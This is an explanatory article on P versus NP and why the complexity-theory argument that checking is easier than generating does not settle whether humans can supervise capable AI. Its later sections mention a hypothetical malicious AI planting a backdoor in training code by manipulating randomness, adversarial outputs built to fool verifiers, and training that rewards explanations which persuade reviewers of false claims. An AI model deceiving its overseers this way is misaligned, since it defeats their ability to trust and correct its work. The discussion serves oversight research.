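# Misuses of the P versus NP analogy in judging AI outputs

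## P, NP and certificates

The P versus NP problem in theoretical computer science is, loosely, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook posed it in 1971, which makes it the youngest of the seven problems in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it.

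People who expect humans to be able to supervise capable AI systems often say that checking an answer is easier than producing it, and cite P versus NP in support. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John D. Cook writes that an unreliable AI is acceptable where verifying a solution is far easier than generating one. He links this idea to P versus NP in one footnote and warns in another that the link is "kinda subtle"; the subtlety lies in how P and NP are defined.

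### Decision problems and P

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that applies to every string in a formally defined set of inputs. An example is "Is this whole number composite?", where the inputs are strings of digits and composite means a product of two smaller whole numbers. Complexity theorists write L for both the problem and the set of inputs whose answer is yes, so "x is in L" means that the answer for x is yes.

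A decision problem in this sense covers infinitely many inputs, and it can be difficult only because a single algorithm must handle them all. Any one input is easy. For example, a program that always prints "yes" is correct when asked whether 91 is composite (7 × 13). The usual popular illustration obscures this. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) explains P versus NP with a Sudoku puzzle, which is painstaking to fill in and quick to check. But there are only finitely many nine-by-nine puzzles, so a stored table could in principle answer them all. Sudoku becomes a decision problem that complexity theory can classify only when the grids can be arbitrarily large.

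The length of an input x, written |x|, is the number of symbols in it, and running time is a function of this length. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on any input of length n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 40. Trial division, which tries every possible divisor of a number up to its square root, does not run in polynomial time. A 1,000-digit number has length 1,000 but can take about 10⁵⁰⁰ divisions.

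P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm answers correctly on every input in time polynomial in the input's length. For example, deciding whether a list of numbers is in ascending order is in P, because an algorithm can do it in one pass through the list.

### NP and its checker

The definition of NP starts from a checking procedure. A decision problem L is in NP if there are a polynomial-time algorithm V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x:

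x is in L exactly when some string w with |w| ≤ p(|x|) makes V(x, w) = 1.

In that line, x is the input, the string whose answer is in question, and w is a certificate, or witness, a short string that lets the checker V confirm a "yes" answer for x. V reads both strings and outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject, and the same V must work for every input. The length of w is capped because a certificate of exponential length would take exponential time just to read. If the problem is to decide whether x is composite, w can be a divisor of x. V checks that w lies strictly between 1 and x and divides x without remainder, so for x = 91 it accepts the certificate 7.

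The words "exactly when" combine two guarantees. Completeness means that every true claim has some certificate that the checker accepts. For example, every composite number has a divisor one could write down. Soundness means that the checker accepts no certificate for a false claim. Since 97 is prime, the checker will reject anything offered as proof that it is composite. Because of soundness, an accepted certificate shows that the claim is true even if the certificate came from a liar, a lucky guess or a machine that nobody understands.

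Rejection means much less. If someone offers 5 as a divisor of 91, the checker outputs 0, even though 91 is composite. The definition requires only that w exist, not that anyone know how to find it or be able to find it in a reasonable time.

NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". The name comes from an equivalent definition that uses an idealised guessing machine. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate w and run the fast algorithm itself.

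### One formula, checked clause by clause

The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its inputs are formulas built from variables that take the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). Each formula is a string of clauses joined by "and" (∧), and each clause joins three variables or negated variables (¬) by "or" (∨). The question is whether some assignment of values to the variables makes the whole formula true. Take

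F = (x₁∨x₂∨x₃) ∧ (¬x₁∨¬x₂∨x₃) ∧ (¬x₁∨¬x₂∨¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁∨x₂∨x₃)

and the proposed certificate (1,0,1), meaning x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1. The checker substitutes these values and looks for at least one 1 in every clause.

| Clause | Values at (1,0,1) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ | 1, 0, 1 | true |
| ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ | 0, 1, 1 | true |
| ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ | 0, 1, 0 | true |
| ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | true |

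All four clauses hold, so V(F, w) = 1 and the answer for F is yes. With (1,1,0), all three literals in the second clause are 0, so the checker rejects the assignment even though F is satisfiable. Each clause of F excludes exactly one of the eight assignments, which leaves four that satisfy F. Adding four more clauses, each excluding one of those four, would make F unsatisfiable, and the checker would then reject all eight assignments, as soundness requires.

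For three variables, the certificate saves almost no work, since checking it takes four clause checks and there are only 2³ = 8 assignments to try. For 30 variables the number of assignments is 2³⁰, a little over a billion, and for 300 it is 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Checking a certificate also takes longer as formulas gain clauses, but the work grows far more slowly. There are only 35,640,800 different clauses on three distinct variables out of 300, so a machine doing a billion clause checks a second could check a certificate against a formula containing all of them in about 0.04 seconds. At a billion assignments a second, the same machine would need around 10⁷⁴ years to try all 2³⁰⁰.

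A brute-force search on a 3-SAT formula with n variables tries up to 2ⁿ assignments, but faster algorithms exist. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI, and then Anthropic, published AI-produced refutations. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch, reports that OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent and a polynomial factor outside it. For large enough n, that is less than 2^(cn) for every fixed c > 0 but more than any polynomial. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to consider the hypothesis refuted.

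None of this helps with 300 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates, using a simplified model of the running time, that no algorithm of the new design gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Weaker hardness assumptions have also not been refuted. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue that one is plausible which rules out algorithms running in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0.

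### coNP, NP-hard, NP-complete

coNP is the class of decision problems whose "no" answers have short certificates that a polynomial-time checker can confirm. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs to it, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. For the answer yes, nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short for every unsatisfiable formula. A full table of assignments would do the job, but it has 2ⁿ rows. Some problems have certificates on both sides: a divisor shows that a number is composite, and, as Cook mentions, there are certificates of primality that one can verify quickly as well.

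A problem H is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A reduction is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any input of the original problem into an input of H with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for H would therefore give one for every problem in NP, since we could convert the input and then run the algorithm for H. An NP-hard problem need not be in NP. For example, the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, is NP-hard but not in NP, because no algorithm answers it correctly on every input.

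A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also in NP. 3-SAT is the standard example, but there are many others. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* (2026) lists some lighter ones, including whether the player to move in a game of Settlers of Catan can win on that turn. Either all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time or none can, since each one reduces to every other.

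A search problem is the task of finding a solution for a given input, not just deciding whether one exists. For 3-SAT, repeated yes-or-no answers about whether formulas are satisfiable are enough to build a satisfying assignment when one exists.

### What P ≠ NP states

P ≠ NP means that at least one problem in NP has no algorithm that is both polynomial-time and correct on every input. Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT in polynomial time, so 3-SAT is such a problem if any is. P ≠ NP therefore means that every algorithm for 3-SAT either fails to give the right answer on some formula or, for every polynomial, runs longer than that polynomial allows on some formula.

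The claim that P ≠ NP implies nothing about how common hard formulas are. That is a question of average-case hardness, the claim that efficient algorithms fail on a substantial share of inputs from a stated distribution. P ≠ NP also sets no particular running time above the polynomials, so the algorithm of October 2026 is compatible with it. And it concerns what algorithms exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Donald Knuth made this last point in a comment on William Gasarch's third poll of researchers, which appeared in 2019 in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. His example was families of graphs that are closed under deleting or contracting parts of a graph. Every such family provably has a polynomial-time membership test, but the test is known for only a few of them.

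A proof of P ≠ NP would have to exclude every polynomial-time algorithm, including ones that look nothing like a search. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow distinguishes the formal conjecture from the intuitive notion that whatever one can efficiently verify one can efficiently compute, and says that no viable approach to proving the formal conjecture exists. He gives a deliberately silly example of an algorithm for deciding whether a network contains k points that are all joined to one another. It computes the eigenvalues of the network's adjacency matrix and checks whether two of them, at prime-numbered positions, differ by more than 1/k. Fortnow doesn't think this works, but a proof must rule it out, along with infinitely many other procedures just as strange.

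Attempts to prove that P ≠ NP tend to fail at ruling out every possible algorithm. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) argues that one claimed proof, published in a journal, rests on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for satisfiability. Of the 116 purported resolutions that Gerhard Woeginger had catalogued by September 2016, 62 were for P = NP and 49 were for P ≠ NP, according to *our thoughts on pnp* (2020). The post suggests that claims of equality are more common because it is easier to imagine that one has found a single working algorithm than that one has ruled out all of them.

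Opinion among researchers is very different. In Gasarch's 2019 poll, published in Hemaspaandra's column, 109 of 124 respondents (88%) said P ≠ NP, as did 99% of those known to have thought seriously about the problem. Among respondents who chose a side, the share for P ≠ NP has hardly changed, at 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. The share among all respondents rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, which *Guess Which Way?* (2024) takes as a sign of growing confidence. That reading is doubtful because another 22% said they didn't know in 2002, while the 2019 questionnaire offered little room for such answers and nobody gave one.

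Most specialists believe P ≠ NP, but most had also believed the exponential-time hypothesis. Ryan Williams, a prominent exception, told AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated by the news. There is some reason to trust the belief in P ≠ NP more. In a November 2026 post on Computational Complexity, Gasarch published notes on his hardness beliefs that he had written two years earlier. Decades of failed attempts supported all of them. For P ≠ NP he had a further reason, which he found more compelling, that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would bring every problem in NP into P at once. He had no comparable theorem behind the exponential-time hypothesis. His further reason for P ≠ NP is, as he says himself, an argument from implausibility, and it falls short of a proof.

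The closest thing to direct progress came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same terms as the determinant but without the minus signs. Circuits that add and multiply can compute the determinant with a number of gates polynomial in the size of the matrix, and the new proofs are meant to show that no such circuits exist for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that complexity theorists have regarded Valiant's conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. He still calls P ≠ NP a conjecture, and at the end of November Axios described the question as unsettled after 55 years.

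## The argument from P versus NP, and what P ≠ NP would establish

Even if P ≠ NP, as most specialists believe, an argument that uses it to draw conclusions about supervising AI must still connect a statement about algorithms and infinite sets of inputs to people judging a particular piece of work. Jan Leike made a clear attempt at this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), when he led alignment research at OpenAI. He planned to have AI systems do most of the research on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) while people evaluated the results. This saves effort only if evaluating such research is easier than doing it, so Leike includes "evaluation is easier than generation" among his five reasons for optimism.

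Leike first supports the principle with formal problems. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and he takes this to imply that the principle is formally true for a large class of problems. His other examples come from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, employers assess staff in a fraction of the time the work takes, and conference reviewers often agree about papers that took months to write.

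Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some binary data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He admits that his evidence "does not imply" that the principle holds for alignment research, though he thinks it strongly suggests so. He adds that if the principle failed there, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else of the solution. That is a reason to hope the principle holds, but it isn't evidence for it. In a talk two months later, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike reduced the formal argument to the remark that "we believe NP is larger than P", and claimed that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to generate.

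*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) makes a looser version of the argument, appealing to "general theoretical complexity priors". The phrase refers to the theoretical fact that verifying a proof is asymptotically easier than generating one, meaning that the difference grows with the size of the problem. The essay maps this, "to some extent", onto AI, where judging whether a situation would be good corresponds to verifying, and bringing it about corresponds to generating. But a proof is a certificate for a formally stated theorem, and nothing comparable accompanies the claim that a situation would be good.

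One forum commenter used the passage to argue that alignment will generalise further than capabilities. A sceptic replied that much more work was needed before anyone could claim such a mapping. The first commenter answered with the examples of bosses who check their workers and customers who manage to pick an efficient air conditioner. This answer relies on everyday experience instead of complexity theory, as does most of Leike's list. The sceptic later imagined a misaligned AI system that hands over a million lines of code with the promise that it will cure cancer and do no harm. The sceptic argued that in many cases it would be difficult or impossible to confirm this before running the code.

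### Five premises

The step from P ≠ NP to supervision needs at least five premises, which people who take it seldom state:

1. The task has a predicate, a precise rule that makes every possible output either acceptable or not.
2. A certificate comes with the output.
3. The judge's question has the form "does one exist?", so that a single example settles it.
4. The hard instances are the ones people meet, so that producing an acceptable output really is difficult in the cases at hand.
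5. This judge, whether a person or a model, performs the check well.

If all five hold, the judge can recognise an acceptable output with far less work than it would take to produce one. They do hold, for example, when someone gives an AI system a hard 3-SAT formula with 300 variables and asks for a satisfying assignment. The rule is that every clause must contain at least one true literal. The assignment is its own certificate, one satisfying assignment settles the question, and a laptop can do the check without error.

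Suppose the request is for a plan to train a safer model. Nobody has written down a rule that sorts all possible plans into good and bad. The plan may come with supporting arguments, but not with a string that a fixed procedure could use to confirm them. The judge is partly checking that the plan has no hidden flaw, which no single example can show. Nobody knows how hard the request is compared with others of its kind, and the judge may be a tired reviewer who has only an afternoon.

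P ≠ NP establishes none of the five premises. It concerns formally defined decision problems, so it applies only where there is already a precise rule. The definition of NP guarantees that a certificate exists for every "yes" answer, but not that anyone has it or will provide it. P ≠ NP does not turn other kinds of questions into existence questions, and it implies nothing about how common hard inputs are. The checker V in the definition is an algorithm that is always correct, and no theorem connects it to a human reader or a language model.

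What P ≠ NP does supply is a limit on solving. For every NP-complete problem, it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that is right on all inputs. A supervisor can do without this half of the comparison. The half that she needs, easy checking, comes from the problem's membership in NP, which somebody has to establish for each problem by exhibiting a checker. If someone proved P = NP tomorrow, the checker for 3-SAT would run exactly as fast as it does today. The gap between solving and checking would shrink because solving had become easier, and the judge would be better off, since she could in principle work out the answers without any certificate. (Only in principle, because a polynomial running time can still be impractically long.)

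A judge who receives only the formula and the claim that it is satisfiable, without a certificate, faces the original decision problem, which is hard if P ≠ NP. Leike's encrypted dog is a similar case. With the key, the judge could decrypt the file and look at the picture. Without it she can't, although the file was easy to produce. During Leike's 2023 talk, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures are the reverse, since they are very hard to produce without the secret key but everyone can verify them. Leike agreed. In these examples, whether producing or judging is easier depends on who holds the key and what the other side gets to see.

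P ≠ NP would not establish that factoring is hard, even though factoring is a favourite example of a problem whose answers are easy to check. Cook describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Verifying the answer takes a split second, while finding it is practically impossible. But nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and few researchers expect it to be, since every problem in NP would then have short certificates for its "no" answers too. Factoring could therefore be easy even if P ≠ NP. The evidence that it is hard is that people have long tried and failed to find a fast method.

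### The selection error

NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The ease of checking them therefore gives no information about how often checking is easy among tasks in general, or among the tasks that people want to hand to AI systems.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes this objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He writes that people who have spent a lot of time on P versus NP get the intuition that verification is easier than generation from problems whose solutions are all easy to verify. They can conclude only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation", which he calls a less impressive claim.

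Even the weaker claim, that every problem in NP is easier to check than to solve, is too strong. NP also contains every problem in P, and no certificate makes it noticeably easier to decide whether a list is in ascending order. If P ≠ NP, then some problems in NP, including all the NP-complete ones, are harder to solve than to check. Leike is right that this is a large class, but it isn't a sample of any wider class.

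Many well-studied problems probably lie outside NP. One is deciding whether White can force a win from a given chess position, on boards of arbitrary size. This problem is complete for exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. If every winning position had a short certificate, every exponential-time problem would be in NP, which few researchers expect. Leike mentions chess as a game in which one can tell who is ahead from material and position, but he means a rough impression and concedes that evaluating a position well can be difficult.

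His list of formal problems also includes a doubtful example, model checking, which is the problem of determining whether every possible run of a system obeys a specification. When the specification is written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for the purpose, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows of a kind of certificate that is short for every system that obeys its specification.

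A narrower claim avoids the selection error. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay about training AI systems, says that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Its examples include sudoku and Instagram. A team of engineers took many years to write Instagram, but anyone can quickly check that the website works. This claim needs no theorem, but it leaves open which tasks qualify. Instagram qualifies if "works" means that the pages load and the photos appear, but a visitor cannot find out in the same way whether the site leaks private messages.

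### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth backs his objection with an example in which generation is easier than verification. Writing a program that satisfies the predicate "this program halts" is trivial, but verifying that a given program satisfies it is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

Verification is impossible in this example because one procedure must handle every program, not because any particular program is beyond analysis. As one commenter under Wentworth's post observed, the question of whether a program halts is computable for any single program, for the same reason that the question about 91 was easy, even if we don't know which answer to print. Generation requires only one program, which the generator can choose. Another commenter noted that the simplest halting programs are also simple to verify, since one only has to see that they contain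 no loops or recursive calls.

A third commenter thought that a fair comparison would require the generator to produce all programs that halt, but was not quite right to say that this is also impossible. A machine can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and print each one that stops. Every halting program eventually appears on the list, but no machine can determine, for every program not yet listed, whether it will ever appear.

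The same commenter offered a better example, which involves nothing uncomputable. A semiprime is a product of two primes. You can generate a large one by multiplying two large primes, but as far as anyone knows, you have to factor a number to recognise it as a semiprime. Recognising semiprimes is in NP, with the two primes as the certificate. So even inside NP, producing an acceptable output can be much easier than judging it, if the producer doesn't share the certificate.

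One reader complained that "generate" had changed its meaning halfway through the post. In discussions of P versus NP it means finding a solution to a given problem, such as a satisfying assignment for a formula that somebody else chose, but in the halting example it means finding a problem that has a given solution. The complaint is fair, so the example does not contradict P ≠ NP. But the argument about supervision still fails, because many requests to AI systems resemble Wentworth's generation task. A user asks for a program, plan or design with a certain property, and the AI system chooses which one to provide.

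### A free choice of proof system

Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that P ≠ NP deserves a little more credit. P and NP, she pointed out, are classes of decision problems and not of proof systems. A proof system is a choice of what counts as a certificate, together with a sound and complete procedure for checking it. Kosoy grants that within one fixed proof system it can be easier to generate proofs than to verify them. But if we fix the decision problem and may choose any proof system for it, verifying cannot be harder than generating. Her argument runs as follows:

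1. Let S₁ be any proof system for the problem, and let A be an algorithm that finds an S₁-proof for an input x if one exists and otherwise outputs "nope".
2. Define a second proof system, S₂, in which the only proof is the empty string. To verify x, the checker runs A(x) and accepts if A finds an S₁-proof.
3. S₂ is sound and complete because A is always right, so verifying in S₂ is no harder than generating in S₁.

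Kosoy calls this the trivial part, since it only restates that P lies inside NP. In her wording, the substance of P ≠ NP is that for some problems, verification is tractable in some proof system while generation is intractable in every proof system.

The argument is correct, but it helps a judge very little. If A solves 3-SAT with 300 variables by trying every assignment, then under S₂ the judge receives no assignment and has to run A herself, which takes around 10⁷⁴ years. Checking is no harder than producing only in the sense that she can always redo the producer's work. This bound doesn't help people supervise a capable AI system, because the point of supervising one is to judge work they could not have done themselves. A also has to be right on every input, including when it reports that no proof exists, and nobody can guarantee that for a language model.

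The reply also doesn't resolve the halting example. The decision problem corresponding to Wentworth's generation task is "does a halting program exist?" The answer is yes, and the empty string is a sufficient certificate. But the judge already knew that halting programs exist. She wanted to know whether the program she was given halts, and the switch to S₂ makes that program irrelevant.

The reply has since been misused in another forum discussion. A sceptic there gave the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, as an example of something extremely difficult both to prove and to verify. A commenter cited Kosoy to argue that the conjecture cannot be harder to verify than to prove. But the conjecture is a single input, not a decision problem with infinitely many inputs, so complexity theorems are trivial when applied to it. The commenter conceded that a proof might be very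 hard to verify in practice.

### "Try again"

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted that verification is sometimes harder than generation but doubted that this matters for delegating work to AI. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. He can do it by making a 12-inch pile. If someone brings him a pile of 6.0000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments to check whether it passes, and he would have to settle exactly what "tall" means, but he can ask for a taller pile instead.

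Christiano would treat programs the same way. Suppose he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. That program halts only if the axioms are inconsistent. He would just say "try again" rather than try to work out whether it halts.

In the terms used for certificates and checkers, Christiano gives up completeness but keeps soundness. A judge who accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls will reject many programs that halt, but every program she accepts will halt. Turing's theorem rules out a procedure that classifies every program correctly, but it allows one that errs only by rejecting too much, and a cooperative producer can easily satisfy such a judge. This seems to fully answer the halting example as an argument against delegation.

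It works because some halting programs obviously halt, but not every predicate has such easy cases. Another commenter in the thread suggested the predicate "this is the cryptographic hash of a prime number". A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a string from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Suppose the hash is 256 bits long and the prime must be below 2¹⁰⁰. The producer can pick a prime and hash it in a moment. There are about 10²⁸ such primes, so a judge who hashed a billion of them a second would need some 600 billion years to try them all. Sending the string back doesn't help, because the next one will look equally random, so she has to ask for the prime.

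Wentworth himself objected that the main trouble is adversaries, possibly implicit ones, rather than borderline cases. In his view, an adversary makes verification hard because the verifier must work for every input the adversary might choose, including those picked to fool both the verification procedure and the person using it. Such a producer would heap a little sand over a crate, which Christiano would see no reason to send back, rather than bring him a pile of 6.0000001 inches.

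Christiano responded that the theorems about undecidable programs have no bearing on this danger. Someone could write a program that looks certain to run forever but stops because of a subtle trick. But Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, does not show that such tricks are easy to hide. Christiano expected that somebody else could point the trick out to him, and he and Wentworth went on to argue about whether this holds for security flaws.

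Leike is closer to Wentworth on adversaries than his slogan suggests. He warns that adversarially constructed inputs may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. His example is a malicious AI system that plants a backdoor in the training code it writes by secretly manipulating the source of randomness, which an evaluator who has never heard of this technique will miss. He also says that if reviewers cannot run a piece of code before approving it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Generation would then be easier than evaluation in the kind of work that his plan would hand to AI systems.

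Neither Christiano nor Wentworth ended up relying on P ≠ NP. Christiano thought that most people's intuitions come from everyday experience, such as finding it easier to review papers than to write them, or seeing investigators catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth agreed that the intuitions come from experience but suspected a selection error, because work that is easy to verify is also the easiest to outsource, so people who delegate mostly see tasks of that kind. He added that reviewing is easier than writing only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that if errors in a paper carried the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write one either.

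He has the stronger argument on that last point, since a comparison has to hold both jobs to the same standard, but the worry about selection remains. Christiano also said that delegation requires only a meaningful probability of catching fraud, not a high one. That is plausible where the threat of exposure deters the producer and a single undetected failure is tolerable. It is much less plausible for research that will shape the next generation of AI systems, which Leike himself thinks needs more intense scrutiny than other work.

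The part of the argument that survives is a conditional claim that doesn't rely on complexity theory. A judge can supervise work she could not have produced if she has a rule that no bad output passes, even when the producer is trying to beat it, and if the producer can find good outputs that do pass. Engineers sometimes create these conditions deliberately. When a sceptical reader of Wentworth's post asked for practical problems whose solutions are harder to verify than to generate, another reader answered that engineers mostly avoid such problems through design. For example, most websites do not let users post plain HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because harmless HTML is easy to write but hard to verify as harmless. They accept only a simpler format, such as Markdown, that makes harmlessness much easier to ensure. Some of their employees do write HTML, and for them the companies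 rely on code review, which assumes good intent, and on the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Leike's plan needs something like the simpler format for alignment research, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not help anyone design it.

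## Assuming that a certificate comes with the output

In the usual examples of NP problems, the solver's output is also the certificate, like a satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT formula. It is easy to assume that every AI output works this way, and that a judge therefore needs only the output to check it.

Suppose an AI system writes a program and claims that it sorts every list correctly. The claim is about the program, so the program takes the place of the input x in the definition of NP. The certificate w would be a second string, such as a proof that the program sorts correctly. Nobody has to supply that string, and the AI system may not have one.

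### The semiprime example

A semiprime, as in the debate over Wentworth's halting example, is a product of exactly two primes. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a minute with pencil and paper. Someone who sees only 8,633 can check that it is a semiprime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, but she will need 24 divisions to reach its smallest factor, 89. The number 8,671 looks similar but has three prime factors (13, 23 and 29).

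If the producer also hands over 89 and 97, the judge multiplies them and checks that each is prime, which only requires trying to divide them by 2, 3, 5 and 7. If she checked only the multiplication, she could accept a false claim. For example, a producer could claim that 8,671 is a semiprime and offer 13 and 667, which multiply to 8,671, but 667 is 23 × 29.

Having the factors saves the judge little work when the number has four digits, but an enormous amount when it has hundreds. Fast tests can tell whether a large number is prime or composite without finding its factors, but nobody has published an efficient method, for ordinary computers, of confirming that it has exactly two prime factors. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old factoring contest. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli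 GPU a AI agenti*, this took about 4,900 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) at an estimated cost of $414,000. Now that the two factors are public, a laptop can confirm them in a moment.

In late November 2026, rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. unwire.hk's *OpenAI、Anthropic 傳突破 RSA 加密技術* (2026) relays a report in Nature that the breakthrough was unconfirmed, and adds that neither company had published an algorithm that others could check. If such an algorithm exists and is fast enough to use, a judge will not need to be given the factors.

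Whether an output is its own certificate also depends on the request. If a user asks for the prime factors of 8,633, the answer "89 and 97" contains all she needs to check it. If she asks for a semiprime, 8,633 is a correct answer, but she can't confirm this without factoring it herself or getting the factors from the producer.

### What a usable certificate needs

Material that accompanies an output can serve as a certificate if it is short enough for the judge to go through in the time she has, she can check it with her own knowledge and tools, and her check is sound and complete. The two prime factors meet all four requirements if the judge has a computer. For most AI outputs, people have to rely on something else, usually a test suite, a written explanation or, in mathematics, a machine-checked proof.

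### Test suites

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* treats tests as work that people can do in advance, like writing an answer key for a maths competition. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but with "test cases with ample coverage" one can quickly check any solution. Tests are quick, and the judge only needs a machine to run them, but they are sound only if the coverage really is ample. Suppose the tests for a sorting program consist of fifty lists. A program that stores the fifty sorted lists and prints nonsense for everything else will pass.

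OpenAI's audits of two widely used coding benchmarks show how often tests written by professionals are inadequate. In each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem in a public Python project and has to change the code to fix it. The model passes if its change passes hidden tests taken from the project developers' own fix. Before the audit, three experts had screened each task for unfair tests.

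OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description had not mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. One task is to fix a tool that draws diagrams of code but ignores the data types that programmers have declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

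These are failures of completeness, because the tests reject correct work. OpenAI picked tasks that a model tended to fail, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of all 500. This selection also made the audit poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions.

OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, did find such tests. It covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which frontier models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Many of the tests were again too strict, but others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The researcher found this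 fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while the engineers named it as the most common issue in 9.4%.

Those shares count tasks with weak tests, not wrong solutions that passed, and the reviewers examined only the tasks that the filter had flagged. Still, the shares show that tests for the same benchmark can err in both directions. For supervision, weak tests are more dangerous than overly strict ones because they give the judge a reason to trust bad work rather than discard good work. Weak tests also seem hard to recognise, since the two reviews differed by a factor of two even though the engineers had the developers' own solution to compare with.

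### Written explanations and reasoning traces

A judge who relies on an explanation acts as the checker V. Soundness would then require that no text could persuade her of a false claim, and no human reader meets that standard. If a program sorts incorrectly, no valid proof of its correctness exists, but many texts might still convince a tired reviewer that it works. Training an AI system to win approval rewards it for finding those texts. An explanation's persuasiveness is therefore evidence for a claim only to the extent that the judge is harder to persuade when the claim is false.

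Explanations should work best in mathematics, where a proof is supposed to consist of steps that a reader can check. Even there, the check depends heavily on the reader. When OpenAI released its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it noted that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

OpenAI in effect ran a much larger trial of the same kind. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 manuscripts by the model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios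 matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes that ranged from repaired proofs to an outdated citation. Accounts differ on who noticed the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives the company's statement that its own audit found the problems, while other reports credit outside experts.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This is not an error rate, because specialists had hardly begun to read the rest and some revisions were minor. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

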